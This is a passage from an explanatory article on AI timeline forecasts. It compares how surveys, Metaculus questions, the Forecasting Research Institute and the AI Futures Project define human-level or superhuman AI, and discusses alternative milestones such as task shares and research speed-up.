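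The question on the "first general AI system" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour imitation game with questioners who try to expose it as a machine, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and control a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. AI will probably meet the robotics criterion last.

In early 2026, the median forecasts for two Metaculus questions were February 2028 and July 2033, according to Wesney (2026) in *Futures of Intelligence*. By July, Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 and October 2032. The first date had moved six months later and the second nine months earlier, which would be strange if both questions measured distance from a single human level.

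The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines an AGI as an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, at up to five times the cost of a person. This definition sets a higher standard of quality than HLMI does, but it allows a higher price and covers a narrower range of work. It also lets AI fail up to a tenth of the tasks in each job, so an AGI might draft a lawyer's documents perfectly and still be unable to replace the lawyer.

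The median expert expects this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it happens before 2100, which both groups give an 80% chance. Without that assumption, the experts' chance for 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 50%, or 40%. It reaches 50% when the chance with the assumption reaches 62.5%. Experts put the chance with the assumption at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. Comparing the 2050 date with a forecast that doesn't assume success makes the experts seem more confident than they are.

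The panelists also forecast when a majority of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than when it will exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, and expects her colleagues to take five more years to accept that it exists, should answer 2050. Readers criticised another of the panel's questions for the same reason. According to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then reworded its report to make clear that the figure was a prediction of what panelists would say.

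### Milestones measured by the human range

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, focuses on skills that could speed up AI development. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says an "Automated Coder" exists when an AI company "would rather lay off all of their human software engineers" than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" passes a similar test against the best human researchers. These tests compare AI alone with people alone, so AI can pass them even if people could still contribute.

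AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets its highest levels by distances between people. If *t* is the level of the company's best researcher and *m* that of its median researcher, a "Superintelligent AI Researcher" has to reach

*t* + 2 × (*t* − *m*).

Artificial superintelligence has to meet the same standard at virtually all cognitive tasks, using the best people and the median professional as reference points instead of the best and median researchers.

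Chess ratings show how this works. If the median professional is rated 2500, the best human rating of 2882 is 382 points higher. A superintelligent program would have to be twice that distance, or 764 points, above the best human, which is a rating of 3646. It would score about 99% against the best human. If the median professional is rated 2600, the program needs only 3446. Raising the median by 100 points lowers the bar by 200, so the result depends heavily on who counts as a professional. In tic-tac-toe, every practised adult plays perfectly, so the distance is zero and perfect play would count as superintelligent.

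"Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It ranks above the two levels for research and below superintelligence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, and give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. They moved to earlier dates in November, mainly because of a METR report on how fast Anthropic is making progress. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz also moved to earlier dates, but he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%.

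*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that in August three of the group's forecasters still had median forecasts of November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030 for the Automated Coder. The later two dates hardly fit the group's new forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also be able to code.

| Forecast | Latest median | Last skill it probably waits for |
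|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2042 | The hardest task of any kind, done for less than a worker's pay |
| Full automation of labour | 2098 | The hardest occupation, including physical ones |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | August 2028 | Learning a video game quickly or passing as a person |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 | Assembling a model car |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Most of the work in the office job that is hardest for AI |
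| Automated Coder | November 2027 to January 2030 (in August) | Running a software project without people |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | Judging which experiments are worth doing |
| TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 | The mental skill at which AI is weakest |

Different people made these forecasts, so definitions don't explain all of the differences. The panel's experts give a later date for AGI than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey give for HLMI, even though the panel's AGI doesn't have to do physical work. Only the survey's pair of questions comes close to isolating the effect of wording, because the same population was asked both at the same time.

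The forecasters also disagree about the order in which AI will acquire skills. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupations would be among the last to be automatable, respondents named computing and mathematical jobs most often (91 answers), ahead of jobs in science (77) and healthcare (56). The AI Futures Project expects AI to replace AI researchers before it can do the rest of white-collar work. If the project is right, AI will acquire fairly early a skill that many of those respondents expected to be among the last.

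### Is human level the wrong thing to forecast?

Critics of these forecasts think that whether AI reaches general human level matters much less than whether it has the skills a particular effect requires. AI could cause mass unemployment, speed up science or threaten people's control over it without matching people at everything. An AI's lack of a skill is reassuring only if the harm in question requires that skill. An AI that doesn't understand grief, for example, might still be able to break into a bank's computers.

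AI may find a substitute even for the skills that an effect seems to require, as chess programs did by calculating further ahead. An AI with poor judgement about which experiment to run might make up for it by running all of them, if it had enough computing power. Even Go programs that could beat the best professionals turned out to have a blind spot that much weaker players could exploit.

Some effects of AI can also come later than human-level performance. An AI researcher that was no better, faster or cheaper than a person would speed up research only as much as hiring one more person. A faster one could still run into limits on hardware, electricity or data. For some questions, general ability may hardly matter. Most people think animals deserve moral consideration even though animals fail nearly every human test, so we may not be able to judge from those tests whether an AI deserves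 it.

These critics say "human-level" becomes less useful as AI gets closer to it. Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI makes a similar point about the term AGI in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. He says the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

The Random Archivist's *2027* reports that OpenAI rated its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, "High" for AI self-improvement in November 2026, a level at which it considers extra safeguards necessary. Yet GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier, failed 27% of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the kind of computer use that most office jobs require. The newer model may do better, and we don't know how people would score. Still, someone who waited for AI to do office work reliably before worrying about self-improvement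 would have been waiting when OpenAI gave the "High" rating.

But the threshold itself refers to people. OpenAI's 2025 framework described "High" self-improvement as roughly the effect of giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI did specify which people and which work it meant.

### Why forecasters still compare AI with people

Many of the effects forecasters care about depend on competition between AI and people. An employer decides whether to hire a person or use an AI, and an attacker's program has to get past human defenders. AI Impacts thinks that whether AI can replace people at the same cost also matters when AI is used to speed up AI research. These examples support comparing AI with people in particular jobs, but they don't show that AI has to match people in every job before it has important effects.

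Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* accepts that there is no single human level, because people differ greatly and AI's strengths are uneven. It still considers named levels essential, though crude, for discussing AI's effects on society. Its "full AGI" must match top experts at essentially every mental task, which it notes no human can do. The name is useful in policy discussions as long as nobody confuses this standard with an average person's ability.

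A shared milestone also lets people compare forecasts over time. Because AI Impacts kept its wording the same, we know that researchers' date for HLMI moved forward by 19 years between 2016 and 2024. We can't compare forecasts of "AGI" in general this way, since the people who predicted it in 2016 and 2024 may have meant different things.

Scoring forecasts is harder, because someone has to decide whether the event has happened. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Suppose someone gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. A judge who agrees with Brockman that it has arrived would score the forecast 0.1² = 0.01, while one who agrees with Marcus that it hasn't would score it 0.9² = 0.81.

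Narrower questions work better. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

### What could forecasters use instead?

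Three kinds of milestone avoid waiting for AI to match people at everything.

| Milestone | What it measures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific threshold | Whether AI can do something with a known effect | Effects that AI achieves in ways nobody listed |
| Share of tasks automated | How much of people's work AI could do | Which tasks remain, and how much depends on them |
| Research speed-up | How much faster AI development is going | Effects outside research, and often the cause of the speed-up |

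Task-specific thresholds are the most useful for deciding when to add safeguards, but setting one requires knowing in advance which skills a system needs to produce a given effect. The Go programs show how difficult that is. An expert listing the skills needed to beat a champion would probably have included the skill that the programs turned out to lack, so the programs would have beaten champions before reaching a threshold based on that list.

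Forecasters can describe progress toward human-level AI by predicting what share of tasks AI will be able to do by a given date. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018 for *Forecasting Transformative AI*. The median respondent thought that AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks people are paid for, and gave it a 50% chance of being able to do 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50. On that forecast, the share would rise by 68.5 percentage points in the first 25 years and by 9 in the next 25. A forecast of when AI will be able to do all tasks would not show this slowdown.

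But there is no agreed list of tasks to count, so there is no good way to check the respondents' forecast that AI would be able to do 40% of them by 2023. The count is easier inside one company. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated these figures and got a date of late 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Their extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, but the 2018 survey predicted the opposite for work in general.

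Research speed-up directly measures AI's effect on research progress. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. They stress that this is a larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If limited computing power meant that progress grew only with the square root of the researchers' work, employees would have to become 1.7², or about 2.9, times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast.

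Outsiders can't check most of this. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests exaggerate what AI can do on the messier research inside AI companies, and that data from OpenAI and Google show a widening gap between test scores and performance on that research.

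Forecasts based on speed-up are also very sensitive to its present value. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead describe a simple model of how much AI speeds up coding. If *u* is the present speed-up, the model assumes that *u* − 1 doubles every *d* months until *u* reaches the value for an Automated Coder. With Kokotajlo's estimates of 5 months for the doubling time and 20 for the final value, the wait is

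5 × log₂(19 / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo thinks that AI made coding twice as fast in August 2026, which gives a forecast of May 2028. Anthropic's employees had estimated that AI sped them up 4 times on average, which would move the forecast to September 2027. A METR study found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, and the lower figure would move it to spring 2030. The employees' and METR's figures are probably both biased, since employees may overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR thought that people who expected AI to help were less likely to join its study.

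Faster coding and better test scores also don't remove every delay in research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that researchers face unclear goals and need a long time to find out whether a new algorithm improves a model. It describes a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two years. Specialists in AI forecasting gave this a 20% chance and superforecasters 8%. When asked to assume that AI was better than human researchers at month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their figure only to 18%. They apparently thought that even such an AI would probably not triple the rate of progress.
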